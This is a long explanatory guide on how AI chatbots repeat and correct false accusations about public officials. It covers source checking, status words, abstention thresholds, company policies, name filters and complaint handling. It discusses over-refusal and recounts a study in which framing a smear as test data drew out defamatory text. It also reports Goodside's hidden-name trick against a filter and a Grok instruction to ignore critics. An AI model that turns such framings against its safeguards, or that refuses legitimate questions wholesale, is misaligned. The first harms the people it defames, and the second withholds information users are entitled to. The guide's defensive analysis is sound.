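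Sources also often support only part of a claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to back their medical claims with word-for-word quotations. Depending on the model, the quotations fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of the claims that had one. Most of the rest were partly supported, and few were entirely unsupported. A partly supported accusation can still be badly wrong, for example if the source supports "an audit opened" but the system writes "an audit opened into her bribes."

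Checkers can also be too strict. *Peerify* (2026) tested checkers on claims from reviews of scientific papers and examined 150 errors. In 83, the checker found the right passage but did not mark the claim as supported because a small detail was missing. A developer might want this strictness for accusations, but it could also lead the checker to delete a sentence saying that an audit found no wrongdoing. It would make sense to use a stricter cut-off for claims that accuse an official than for claims that clear one.

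Different checkers also flag different claims. Goo and colleagues ran five of them on the same AI-written answers to scientific questions and got unsupported rates from about 3% to 18%. Much of the difference came from strict checkers rejecting good citations. In a closer comparison of three checkers on 300 cited sentences, 60% to 80% of the citations flagged by any one checker were approved by at least one of the other two. A low advertised rate of unsupported claims therefore means little unless the company names the checker it used.

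Paying for a bigger model may not help. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight models on 624 pairs of claims and sources and found no statistically significant difference in how well they judged whether the source supported the claim. Choosing realistic test cases probably matters more. Goo and colleagues set a cut-off that caught 90% of unsupported citations when the cited passages had little to do with the claims. The same cut-off caught only 37% in a harder set, where the passages were on the right topic but didn't fully support the claims. A developer who wants to catch false accusations should therefore set the cut-off using near misses like the April report about Port Alder.

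How to combine several checkers depends on which mistake does more harm. The tool that Hobbs and Hinson built counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree, because false alarms waste reviewers' time and lead them to ignore the tool. That rule is sensible for most documents. For an accusation against a named official, it seems better to hold the claim back after a single objection, since leaving out a true sentence usually does less damage than publishing a false charge.

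### How well AI products cite their sources

Tests of AI products in public use show that many answers would fail these checks. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest. For their report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers to 30 news questions in 14 languages. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025.

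The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers and included claims that the cited page did not support, missing sources, and sources the journalists could not verify. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20%. The assistants were similarly accurate, but Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation, and some quotations appeared to be invented.

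Several of the failures correspond to steps in the procedure. Out-of-date information was among the most common problems. For example, Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Gemini attributed a disputed claim about Elon Musk to Wikipedia, which attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited an article behind a paywall, so a reader could not trace the claim to its origin. When Perplexity searched a Georgian broadcaster's website for a different allegation and found nothing, it concluded that, according to the broadcaster, the event had not happened. That error favoured the person concerned, but a checker should not treat the absence of a report as either a denial or a confirmation.

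The study has some limits as a guide to accusations. Most of its questions were about general news. Each question began by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have caused some of the sourcing failures, as the EBU and BBC acknowledge in Gemini's case. The graders also worked for organisations with a stake in how AI companies use their journalism. The assistants showed signs of progress in the BBC's share of the answers, where the proportion with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. The EBU was still citing the October figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

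The Tow Center's earlier study, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025), tested whether AI search tools can trace a text to its origin. Researchers at Columbia University gave eight tools excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles and expressed doubt in only 15 answers. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages.

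The researchers had chosen excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article among the first three results. At least in 2025, then, someone checking the claim about Marsh would have done better to paste a distinctive sentence into a search engine than to ask a chatbot where it came from. The tools also sometimes cited republished copies. Perplexity Pro did so for three of the ten *Texas Tribune* articles, although Perplexity had a partnership with that newspaper. The Tow Center ran each query only once and notes that its task was not typical of what users ask.

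Later tests suggest that AI answers have become more accurate but not correspondingly easier to verify. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) examined 1,609 of Google's AI Overviews on factual questions. About 91% gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the sources they cited. Of the individual claims, 67% were supported. The company Oumi also tested two generations of Google's model on 158 questions. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were correct but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%.

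Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that the answer key contained errors. Errors in the key could affect the 91%, but not whether a cited page supports a claim. More seriously, Oumi compared each claim only with the fragment of the page that Google's link pointed to. The support may sometimes have been elsewhere on the page, and Goo and colleagues found that checking only the start of a passage inflates the unsupported rate several times over. Oumi also sells tools for building the kind of checker it used. The 39% could well be too low, but the drop between the two generations is harder to dismiss because the same method produced both figures.

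The sources themselves were often weak. Facebook and Reddit ranked second and fourth among the 5,380 sources in the same data, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. A Facebook page would often be no better than the anonymous post as a source for an accusation against a deputy mayor, though it can be a good source for a shop's opening hours.

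Tools that read many pages and write a long report also cite sources inaccurately. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that citation accuracy in such reports ranged from 40% to 80%, and that the systems often listed links they never used, which made the reports look better checked than they were.

Readers may also not know whose reporting they are relying on. For *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), researchers at McGill University asked four models with web search about 140 Canadian news articles. The models linked to a Canadian news site in 52% of answers but named a Canadian outlet in the text of only 28%. When asked for sources, they named one in 74% to 97% of answers, so they could have done so without being asked. When the original story was behind a paywall, the models tended to find a free version, which makes it more important to trace copies back to the original.

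A recent test by NPR and the company NewsGuard had better results. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The testers put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. But war propaganda attracts professional fact-checkers, whose articles a chatbot can find, while probably nobody has published a fact-check of a forum post about the deputy mayor of Port Alder.

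### What grounding cannot do

Grounding, the requirement that an identified source support each claim, would have removed most of the draft about Marsh, but it does not ensure that the source is true. Hoodline falsely reported that a Californian district attorney faced a murder charge. An accurate chatbot summary of that report would have met the requirement and still repeated a false accusation. In many countries, the chatbot's company could also have been liable for republishing it.

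*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. Support checkers test only the second. When Goo and colleagues tried their chosen checker on a set of medical studies whose conclusions had to be classed as yes or no, its verdicts matched the right answers hardly better than chance. They had expected this, because the checker only compares a claim with a passage and does not test whether the passage is right.

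Accepting accusations only from approved sources, such as courts, official auditors and large newspapers, would have kept out the forum post and all three blogs. It would also keep out a local reporter who is the first to document a real bribe, and a whistleblower who reports wrongdoing before a court has ruled on it. Even official auditors can miss wrongdoing, because they may examine only some of the contracts or answer to the people responsible for them. Such a rule would protect dishonest officials almost as well as honest ones, especially in towns where one small news site does all the reporting.

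There seems to be no good measurement of how often small outlets are right before large ones, and Bridgman and Owen's audit covered only national outlets. The case of Texas legislator Giovanni Capriglione shows why ranking outlets can't easily settle the matter. An interview on the small website Current Revolt contained both the story of an affair, which he partly confirmed, and an unproven allegation, which he denied. A list of approved outlets would have let both claims through or blocked both, depending on whether it included Current Revolt.

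Grading the evidence for each claim is better than grading the reputation of the site. Suppose a former clerk in Port Alder, writing under her own name on one of the three blogs, published bank records that appeared to show payments to an official. The blog would still be obscure, but readers could check the records and ask the bank, the official and the clerk about them. Software could detect that the page contained documents and a named witness and send it to a person, who would have to judge whether the records were genuine. The chatbot should withhold the accusation until that review is complete.

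Checking the sources first would mean that some true accusations reach voters later. This delay matters more as people come to rely on the AI summary instead of reading the clerk's post.

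## Wording an allegation and deciding when to decline

After checking its sources, a chatbot still has to decide what to tell the user who asked whether Lena Marsh is corrupt. It has four choices:

- state a finding, if a court, auditor or ethics body has made one
- report a proceeding, with its status and date
- say that it found no reliable support for the accusation
- decline to answer

Saying that a search found no reliable support for an allegation is usually more helpful than declining to answer, because the user learns that the allegation was checked and what the result was. But that statement is true only if the system did search. A model answering from its training alone should therefore say "I can't confirm that" rather than "I found no evidence".

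### What each status word means

An AI system can make a false accusation from an accurate source by using the wrong verb, so developers should define each word that describes the stage an accusation has reached.

| Word | What must have happened | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Rumoured | People repeat a claim that nobody identifiable has backed with evidence | Whether anyone with knowledge ever made the claim |
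| Accused | An identifiable person or body has made a specific allegation | Whether any evidence supports it |
| Investigated | An authority has opened an inquiry into this person's conduct | Whether the inquiry found anything |
| Charged | A prosecutor has brought a formal criminal charge | Whether the person is guilty |
| Convicted | A court has found the person guilty or accepted a guilty plea | Whether an appeal is pending or has succeeded |
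| Cleared | An authority has ended the matter in the person's favour | What the authority examined, and why it ended the matter |

"Investigated" is easy to misuse, as in the draft that described the audit of harbour contracts as an investigation of Marsh. "Accused" can mislead even when it is accurate. Somebody on the forum did accuse the deputy mayor, without evidence, but a reader who sees "accused" will probably assume that a named person made the accusation.

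"Cleared" covers different events. A jury may have acquitted the official, which means the prosecution did not prove its case to the criminal standard. A prosecutor may have dropped the charge because a witness moved abroad, or an appeal court may have overturned a conviction on a point of procedure. It is better to name the event, as in "a jury acquitted her in 2023", and let the reader judge how much it settles.

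These words also don't always have exact equivalents in other legal systems. In France, a judge can place someone under formal investigation (*mise en examen*). English-language reports sometimes translate this as "charged", although it comes before any decision to send the person to trial. Civil courts find people liable rather than guilty, and many settlements include no admission of wrongdoing. A system limited to the six words in the table will get some of these cases wrong, so it needs to be able to quote and explain the original term.

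Models often make a claim sound more certain when they rewrite it, so developers shouldn't let the model choose the verb that describes an allegation. They can store the allegation's status, the authority and the date as separate fields during the source check, and have software reject any answer whose verb is stronger than the stored status supports.

### A poor answer and a good one

Here is an answer about Marsh that looks careful, although it repeats a claim with no evidence behind it:

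> Poor answer: "There are unconfirmed rumours that Lena Marsh takes money from a dredging company. She was investigated earlier this year."

The user asked whether Marsh was corrupt and had not mentioned dredging, so the answer introduced them to an unsupported accusation from one anonymous post. Calling it "unconfirmed" does little to undo that. The second sentence misidentifies the audit's target and omits its result, so it reads like corroboration when placed next to the rumour.

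> A good answer is "I found no reliable evidence that Lena Marsh is corrupt. Port Alder's auditor examined the town's harbour contracts this year and reported in September that it had found no wrongdoing. The audit covered harbour contracts only."

This gives the user everything the sources support. The audit is worth mentioning even though it was not about Marsh personally, because a user who asks this question may well have heard about it, and its result is the most useful thing a chatbot can add. If the user asks about the forum post, the chatbot can say that the post is anonymous, offers no evidence, and has no reliable support elsewhere. It doesn't need to repeat what the post alleges.

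A developer who worries about defamation might prefer a firm denial:

> Unsupported denial: "No. Lena Marsh has never taken a bribe, and nobody has ever accused her of anything."

The forum post makes the second half false. The first half may be true, but no source establishes it, because the auditor looked at one set of contracts and nobody has examined the rest of her career. People rarely have enough evidence to support a denial that covers someone's whole life. If evidence against her emerged later, the chatbot would have told voters something false about her honesty.

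### How confident a model should be before it answers

Kalai and colleagues, who argue that ordinary scoring encourages guessing, also propose a rule for when a model should answer. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

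*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

Answering is worthwhile when *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) is greater than zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. The model should therefore answer only when *p* is greater than *t*.

At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 70% confident has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2, so it should abstain. At 95% confidence the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer.

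The penalty is the number of right answers needed to make up for one wrong answer. A penalty of nine, which sets the confidence threshold at 90%, may suit a question about a politician's birthday, but it seems low for a false accusation of bribery. If a model accused people whenever it was just over 90% confident, nearly one in ten of those accusations would be false. If a developer thinks it takes 99 correct answers to make up for one false accusation, the threshold is 99%.

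The rule applies regardless of where the model's confidence comes from, and this matters for denials. On the illustrative figures used earlier, the chance that an official in Marsh's position took money was about 7% after the clean audit, so a model could be 93% confident that Marsh did not. At a threshold of 90%, the rule would allow a flat denial, with an expected score of 0.3. About one in 14 such denials would be wrong, and most of the confidence would come from an assumption about how many officials take bribes. "The auditor found no wrongdoing in the harbour contracts" would score close to 1, because the auditor's report supports it directly. So the model should look for a narrower claim it can support before choosing between a broad answer and silence.

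### Why poor calibration weakens the rule

The rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. If a model reports 95% confidence in a set of accusations but only 70% of them are correct, it loses an average of two points per answer instead of gaining half a point.

A model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident when it accuses people. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right, so its overall calibration looks perfect. If 900 of the questions were about ordinary facts and the other 100 were about accusations, it could have got 855 of the ordinary questions right but only 45 of the accusations. More than half of the people it accused would then be innocent of the charge. Developers should therefore measure calibration on accusations separately, and on small-town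 officials separately from senators.

By the rule of three, a tester would need about 300 independent accusations without an error to show that a model's error rate is below 1%. Asking the same question again adds little, because the answers are not independent. The confidence rule is useful for choosing and stating a threshold, but for accusations it should only be used to block an answer, and high confidence should never replace a source.

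### What the companies' own rules require

OpenAI publishes the most detailed account in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) treats inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person as an execution error, meaning that the model interpreted the task correctly but carried it out badly. The remedies it lists include avoiding factual errors, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves.

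The Model Spec also discourages blanket refusal. The February 2025 version, reviewed by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, included the headings "No topic is off limits", "Do not lie" and "Express uncertainty". Under those headings, a model should answer a question about Marsh without guessing. The first version, from 2024, went further by ranking a hedged right answer above no answer, and no answer above a hedged wrong one. The confidence rule gives the same order, but also puts a number on how much worse a wrong answer is.

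According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The clarification is relevant to questions such as "Why did Marsh take the money?", which assume something nobody has shown. An earlier update, in September 2025, replaced the old style of refusal with "safe completion", which OpenAI expected to make responses near safety boundaries more helpful and transparent.

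The same notes also show pressure in the opposite direction. In March 2026 the company updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Users dislike needless caveats, but a model trained to sound less hesitant could also drop a necessary one, such as "the audit covered harbour contracts only".

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the Model Spec as a statement of how models are intended to behave, which will change as the company learns from use. An official can cite the Spec as evidence of what OpenAI meant its model to do, but not of how often the model does it.

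Companies also have usage policies, which bind their customers. According to a summary by the tracking site ConductAtlas, OpenAI's policies prohibit content that falsely portrays real people in ways that could be defamatory. In 2025, Anthropic's usage policy barred using its models to create misleading information about a person, while xAI's barred violating a person's privacy or right of publicity. These policies let a company act against a customer who deliberately requests a smear, but they don't protect Marsh when a voter asks a question in good faith and the model invents the answer.

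In 2025, Google's guidelines for its Gemini app covered the model's own errors but singled out inaccuracies that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. A false bribery allegation harms a person's reputation first. A better rule would name reputation and specify what the model should do when its only source is an anonymous post, since those cases are the difficult ones.

### Honest questions and requests for a smear

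The chatbot should answer a user who asks "Is Lena Marsh corrupt?", since that user wants to know. It should decline to write "a leaflet saying Marsh takes bribes", because the user has already settled on an accusation that no evidence supports and wants text to spread it. It could offer to write a leaflet about the contracts and what the auditor found instead.

The user's tone is a poor guide to whether a chatbot should decline. An angry resident may want help with a letter asking the auditor to look at more contracts, which is a proper use of the complaints system, while a polite user may ask for a "neutral news report" that presents an unproven charge as fact. The chatbot should consider what the finished text would assert, to whom, and on what evidence. For fiction and satire, it should also consider whether a reader who saw the text without its title would take it as a factual claim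 about a real person.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can apply such distinctions when they act as guards, reviewing a conversation between a user and a chatbot. The guard received a written policy and had to list every rule the chatbot had broken. Defamation was one of ten subjects, and its 30 scenarios included an obituary alleging that a dead mayor took bribes, a campaign flyer accusing a school-board rival of embezzlement, an exposé based on anonymous tips, and a retraction after a newsletter misidentified a burglary suspect. All the people were fictional.

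The policies came in three levels of difficulty. The easiest had about 16 rules. The next added exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29, and the hardest rewrote the policy in invented terminology. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, produced exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases at the easiest level, 35.3% at the next and 12.9% at the hardest. These scores cover all ten subjects, so they don't measure how often the model errs on defamation specifically.

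They also look worse than they are, because one mistake anywhere in the list counts as a failure. If a guard judged each rule independently and was right a little over 96% of the time, it would get all 16 right in about 54% of cases and all 29 right in about 34%. Most of the fall between the first two levels could therefore come from the longer list. The same calculation predicts about 29% at the hardest level, so the drop to 12.9% suggests that the unfamiliar terms caused additional errors.

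For officials, the kinds of mistakes matter more than the total number. In one case outside the defamation set, a chatbot mentioned that some people might credit an AI system as a co-author, then explained that academic guidelines do not allow it. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged the chatbot for suggesting AI co-authorship. This kind of matching on surface wording accounted for 54% of the errors that Zhang and colleagues sampled on rules that apply without exceptions. A guard that makes the same mistake might block "an anonymous post accuses Marsh, but it offers no evidence" because the sentence contains an accusation, which would also keep readers from learning that the post offers no evidence.

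Giving the guard one rule at a time greatly helped some models. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI built for this job, went from 2.0% exact matches to 42.3% at the middle level. Some of that gain came from the researchers also gathering the relevant parts of the policy for each rule. The test had no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether a trained moderator would do better. Still, a developer checking answers about officials has good reason to ask several narrow questions, such as "Does the answer itself assert that she took money?", rather than only whether the answer is defamatory.

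A request for a smear can look like a routine software task. In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) placed models in a workspace and asked them to fill in test cases for software that detects harmful text. Each case needed a user's request, a safe reply and an unsafe reply of at least 50 words. The models wrote the unsafe replies without being given a harmful example. For defamation, the software was a fake-news detector, and the category covered fabricating or amplifying false factual claims that could injure a reputation.

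The 23 models produced 80,539 samples, of which 3,994 fell under harassment, defamation and impersonation combined. These counts don't measure how often models defame people, because they depend on how many rounds the researchers ran, and a round counted only if the model gave an unsafe reply. Only nine of the models were tested on all 57 subcategories, including defamation, and the main comparison of models used harassment to represent the harassment, defamation and impersonation group. The study does show that a plausible technical task can draw out text that a model might refuse to write if asked directly. A developer should therefore apply the same check to "test data" about a real official as to a leaflet about her.

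### Blocking a name

A company can also stop a false accusation by preventing its chatbot from writing the person's name. In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found other names that had the same effect, including Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a criminal, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom it had invented an accusation.

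OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and the name worked again within days. The company did not explain the other blocks at the time, but the sudden error suggests a simple filter that compares the outgoing text with a list. Adding a name to such a list takes minutes and stops every sentence that contains it, without changing the model. Retraining the model can take weeks and may not remove a false association.

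A filter that blocks a person's name also blocks true statements about them. Users could no longer learn from ChatGPT that Hood had helped to expose a bribery scandal. The filter affects everyone else with the same name too, and many people are called David Mayer. If a class register included a blocked name, a teacher might find that ChatGPT could not finish summarizing it. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside showed that someone could also use the filter to interrupt ChatGPT deliberately, by hiding a blocked name in faint type in an image.

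The protection is also incomplete. The names caused no error in OpenAI's developer interface, so products built on the same models could still produce them. A filter for the name "Brian Hood" will miss a false claim that calls him only "the mayor of Hepburn Shire".

OpenAI has not published a list of blocked names, so outsiders can't tell how many remain. A tester can ask the public app for a harmless sentence containing a name, then repeat the request through the developer interface. If only the app fails, a filter is the likely cause. Blocking a name makes sense in an emergency for a few days while engineers fix the answer, if the company sets an end date and tells the user why the answer stopped. A permanent block mostly helps people who have lawyers and harms others who share their names.

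### The case for refusing and the case against

A company could avoid the whole problem by refusing every question about an official's alleged misconduct, and there is a serious argument for doing so. An official can lose an election or a job over a false accusation, and often has no way of knowing who read it. The benefit of a correct answer is smaller, because convictions of officials are usually on record and a voter can find them in a newspaper. Refusal helps small-town officials most, because models are least reliable about them. A model that refuses also can't omit "alleged", confuse two people or miss an acquittal. On this argument, developers should not expose real people to the risk until they can show that their false accusation rate is very low.

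The best argument against refusal is that some officials are guilty. If a court has convicted a mayor of taking bribes and the mayor is standing for re-election, the conviction may be the most important fact a voter could learn. A chatbot that refuses to discuss it protects a corrupt official as much as an honest one. Telling voters to look elsewhere is unlikely to help much, because people who read AI summaries rarely open the sources. The pressure to refuse will also be one-sided, because a powerful official can threaten to sue over an accurate answer, while the residents who would have benefited from it won't know that they missed anything.

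Refusing to answer can harm an innocent official. Suppose a chatbot says it found no misconduct by the mayor and the treasurer, but declines to discuss the deputy mayor. Many users will conclude that the deputy mayor has something to hide. To avoid this, the company would have to make the chatbot refuse to discuss misconduct by any official, even one who has been convicted.

Refusing to discuss any allegation against an official withholds too much that the public needs to know, at least where reliable records exist. The argument for refusal seems stronger for private people, because the public rarely needs to know about allegations against them and the damage can be just as great.

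### Testing a middle rule

Under a middle rule, a chatbot could connect an official with misconduct only if an official record supports the claim or a named journalist has reported it with evidence that others can check. The chatbot would include the claim's status and date. Without such a source, it would say that it found no reliable support and decline only requests to present the accusation as fact.

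The table applies this rule to cases from earlier sections and adds an invented one, the compliant auditor.

| Case | Answer under the middle rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lena Marsh, with an unsupported forum post and a clean audit | No reliable support; the audit found no wrongdoing | Good |
| Brian Hood, whom ChatGPT falsely called a criminal | He reported the bribery | Good, if the model reads his role correctly |
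| Giovanni Capriglione, when only rumours of an affair existed | No reliable support so far | Good, though later than the gossip |
| The San Mateo district attorney, whom Hoodline falsely reported as charged with murder | Prosecutors charged another man | Good, unless the system accepts an AI persona as a named journalist |
| A former clerk's blog with apparent bank records about an official | No answer on the payments until a person reviews the records | Possibly a true accusation delayed |
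| A corrupt official whose auditor ignores the evidence | The audit found no wrongdoing | Misleading |

The rule works well for rumours but less well when institutions fail, for example when an auditor protects the mayor or prosecutors charge opposition politicians for political reasons. The chatbot can reduce the damage by saying who made each finding and what they examined. "The mayor's own office reported no wrongdoing" is much more informative than "the mayor was cleared". The chatbot should also report credible criticism of a court or auditor alongside its findings, although this makes answers longer and requires judgement that software may not have.

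"Named reporting" can also be unreliable, because a byline is easy to fake and anyone with a grudge can sign a blog post. Requiring evidence that others can check guards against this, but it raises the cost of human review by sending reviewers more cases.

No one appears to have tested this rule against full refusal or an unrestricted chatbot. A developer could do so by running all three through the test procedure described earlier. If the rule still produced false accusations about small-town officials, the developer should tighten it for them first, for example by accepting only official records until a person has reviewed the case.

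## Correcting a false accusation after a complaint

Suppose the source checks fail, and the chatbot tells a voter that Lena Marsh takes money from a dredging company. The claim is unproven, but the chatbot attributes it to "several sources" and adds that auditors are investigating her. The voter shows Marsh the answer. She now has to prove that the chatbot gave this answer, and the chatbot's company has to find out why it did and prevent it from doing so again.

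### What Marsh should record and send

Marsh should save the evidence before she complains, because the next person to ask may get a different answer. She needs:

- the exact question and any earlier messages in the conversation
- the full answer, with its links and copies of the linked pages
- the date, the language, the product and any model name it displays
- whether web search and memory were switched on
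- the names of people who saw the answer without her asking them to look

A screenshot alone is weak proof. Google said in a 2024 blog post, *AI Overviews*, that people had shared "a very large number of faked screenshots" of its AI summaries alongside real ones. A shared link to the conversation is much harder to fake because it opens a copy on the company's own site.

The notice should quote the false sentences and deal with each one separately:

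> On 3 November your chatbot answered "Is Lena Marsh corrupt?" with false and unsupported claims about me. The auditor examined the town's harbour contracts, not me, and found no wrongdoing (report attached). Your "several sources" are one anonymous post and three copies of it. I do not take money from anyone, and the post offers no evidence that I do. Please stop the chatbot from repeating these claims, tell me what caused them, and let me know once you have retested the system.

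A specific complaint gives engineers something to search for, whereas "Your AI is defaming me" does not. If the complaint is also dated, it may matter later in court as evidence of what the company knew and when.

### Where to send it and how long it takes

Most large providers treat complaints about false accusations as privacy requests. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, complainants do not need an account but must supply links to the chats, detailed reasons and proof of identity. Anthropic asks for the prompt, screenshots or details of the answer, and any web addresses the answer cited.

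| Product | Where to report a false answer |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's Privacy Portal, under "Remove personal data from ChatGPT responses" |
| Gemini app | The "More" menu below the answer, then "Report legal issue" |
| Google's AI Overviews | The thumbs-down icon or feedback link; a legal complaint needs a separate form |
| Bing and Copilot | The feedback link or button on the page |
| Claude | Anthropic's privacy contact |
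| Grok | xAI's privacy portal, which is also open to people who don't use Grok |

Clicking a thumbs-down icon is not enough if Marsh later needs to prove that she complained. Google warns that a report under its content policies "does not serve as legal notice", and it requires a separate report for each product.

None of these providers gives a date in its instructions by which a false answer will be gone. Under California's privacy law, OpenAI has 45 days to respond to a request, according to ConductAtlas. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) states that the company received 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024, responded in under 72 hours on average, and completed nearly 99% of them at least in part. These figures don't separate false answers from other corrections. Many of the requests were probably about users' own account details, since OpenAI's example of a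 reason for denial is failure to verify an account. xAI recorded no correction requests to its privacy team in 2025 from people who identified themselves as Californians, perhaps because few people know they can make one.

Providers don't promise success either. xAI (2025) says it will make reasonable efforts but that a correction "may not be feasible" because its models are technically complex. Anthropic's policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, has nearly the same wording. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) says the company will consider requests in light of "the technical capabilities of our models". These caveats are fair for retraining a model, but a provider can nearly always block a particular claim in its own product. Marsh should therefore ask for a block first.

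### What the company should do

The company's work has seven steps:

1. Confirm who is complaining and whom the answer is about.
2. Decide whether the claim is false or unsupported.
3. Reproduce the answer.
4. Contain it with a temporary block.
5. Repair the cause.
6. Retest.
7. Tell the complainant what it found, what it changed and what it could not fix.

If the complaint looks credible, the company can temporarily block answers about Marsh while it is still deciding whether the claim is false. Going a few days without those answers does voters little harm.

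Reproducing a false answer can take more than one attempt. In 2024 Microsoft's Copilot falsely accused the German court reporter Martin Bernklau of crimes he had covered. When a journalist at The Register entered his name, Copilot gave a passable summary, according to the article in the AI Incident Database. Microsoft's fix may have been working, or the false answer may have failed to appear by chance. If a false answer appears one time in ten, there is about a 35% chance that ten attempts will all miss it (0.9¹⁰).

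Engineers should then ask the same questions with web search turned off. If the accusation disappears, the cause is probably a page the system fetched. If it remains, the model has learned or invented it, and removing pages will not help.

### What proof to ask for, and how complaints can hide the truth

OpenAI says it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts" and gives weight to authoritative sources such as court decisions. This policy helps an official whom a jury has acquitted, but Marsh has no court decision to send because nobody has charged her with anything.

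A fairer rule would make the required proof depend on what supports the accusation. If the company finds no reliable source for it, it should stop repeating the claim without asking Marsh to prove that a payment never happened. If a record contradicts the claim, as the audit report does here, a copy of that record should be enough. But if a court record or a named journalist's documented reporting supports an accusation, the company should ask for a later ruling, a published correction or a document that shows the mistake. Without one, it should keep the answer and include the official's denial.

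A company needs the stricter standard because people also complain about true reports. The Verge's *Someone is pulling pages off Google with bogus defamation claims* (2016) reports that law professor Eugene Volokh discovered a series of unusual court cases that led Google to drop pages from its search results. Some reputation-management companies apparently asked up to $6,000 a month for this. A court order is therefore not conclusive by itself. A company that receives one should check that it is genuine, that it concerns the same statement, and that the page's author had a real chance to contest it.

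Suppose a court convicted Port Alder's former harbourmaster, another invented official, of theft, and he now complains that ChatGPT is defaming him by mentioning the conviction. A hurried reviewer might approve the request, since refusing means more work and the people who might object, such as voters and the reporter who covered the trial, do not know about the complaint. Before removing a page, the company should therefore tell the page's publisher and allow an appeal. It should also remove only the false claim, not everything about the person. Microsoft's *How to report a concern or contact Bing* is similarly cautious about search results, and limits removals to narrow circumstances so that users can still find relevant information.

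### Comparing the repairs

The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Repair | Speed | Reach | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the bad page from retrieval | Hours | Answers that relied on that page, but not on copies | Loses anything useful on the page |
| Output filter | Minutes to hours | One product; misses other wordings | Can block true statements and people with the same name |
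| Changed instruction | Hours | Every conversation in one product | Can distort unrelated answers |
| Further training | Weeks | Products that adopt the new version | Can make the model refuse too much |
| Editing or unlearning a fact | Hours to days | One version of one model | Can damage other facts |

Removing the forum post is the natural first step in Marsh's case, but the three blogs must be removed too. Search Engine Journal warns that a single article often appears on a dozen other sites, and that AI systems frequently cite those copies. Relying on the websites to act is slow, because Google can keep listing a deleted page for weeks, and Google (2025) says its software can take from several days to several months to revisit a changed page. An AI company can avoid that delay by excluding the pages' addresses from its own retrieval.

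A repair that suppresses an answer without removing its cause may not last. Microsoft tried to remove the false claims about Bernklau, but they came back after a few days, according to The Decoder. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 770* also records that the removal worked only temporarily. Microsoft has not explained why the claims returned.

A company can quickly change the instruction that a chatbot receives before every conversation, once it decides to. In 2024, Grok repeated false election information for ten days before it was corrected, according to five secretaries of state quoted by Fortune (2024). Grok then began directing users with election questions to Vote.gov. The same method can hide criticism. In February 2025, an xAI employee instructed Grok to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump, and the company reversed the change once people noticed (Fortune, 2025).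 A second person should therefore approve any instruction that concerns a named official, and the company should keep a record of it.

### Whether edits and unlearning last

Model editing changes a small part of a model so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. Unlearning trains a model to stop producing certain information while keeping the rest. Both would be attractive when a model has learned a false accusation, because they are meant to fix the model itself without retraining it from scratch.

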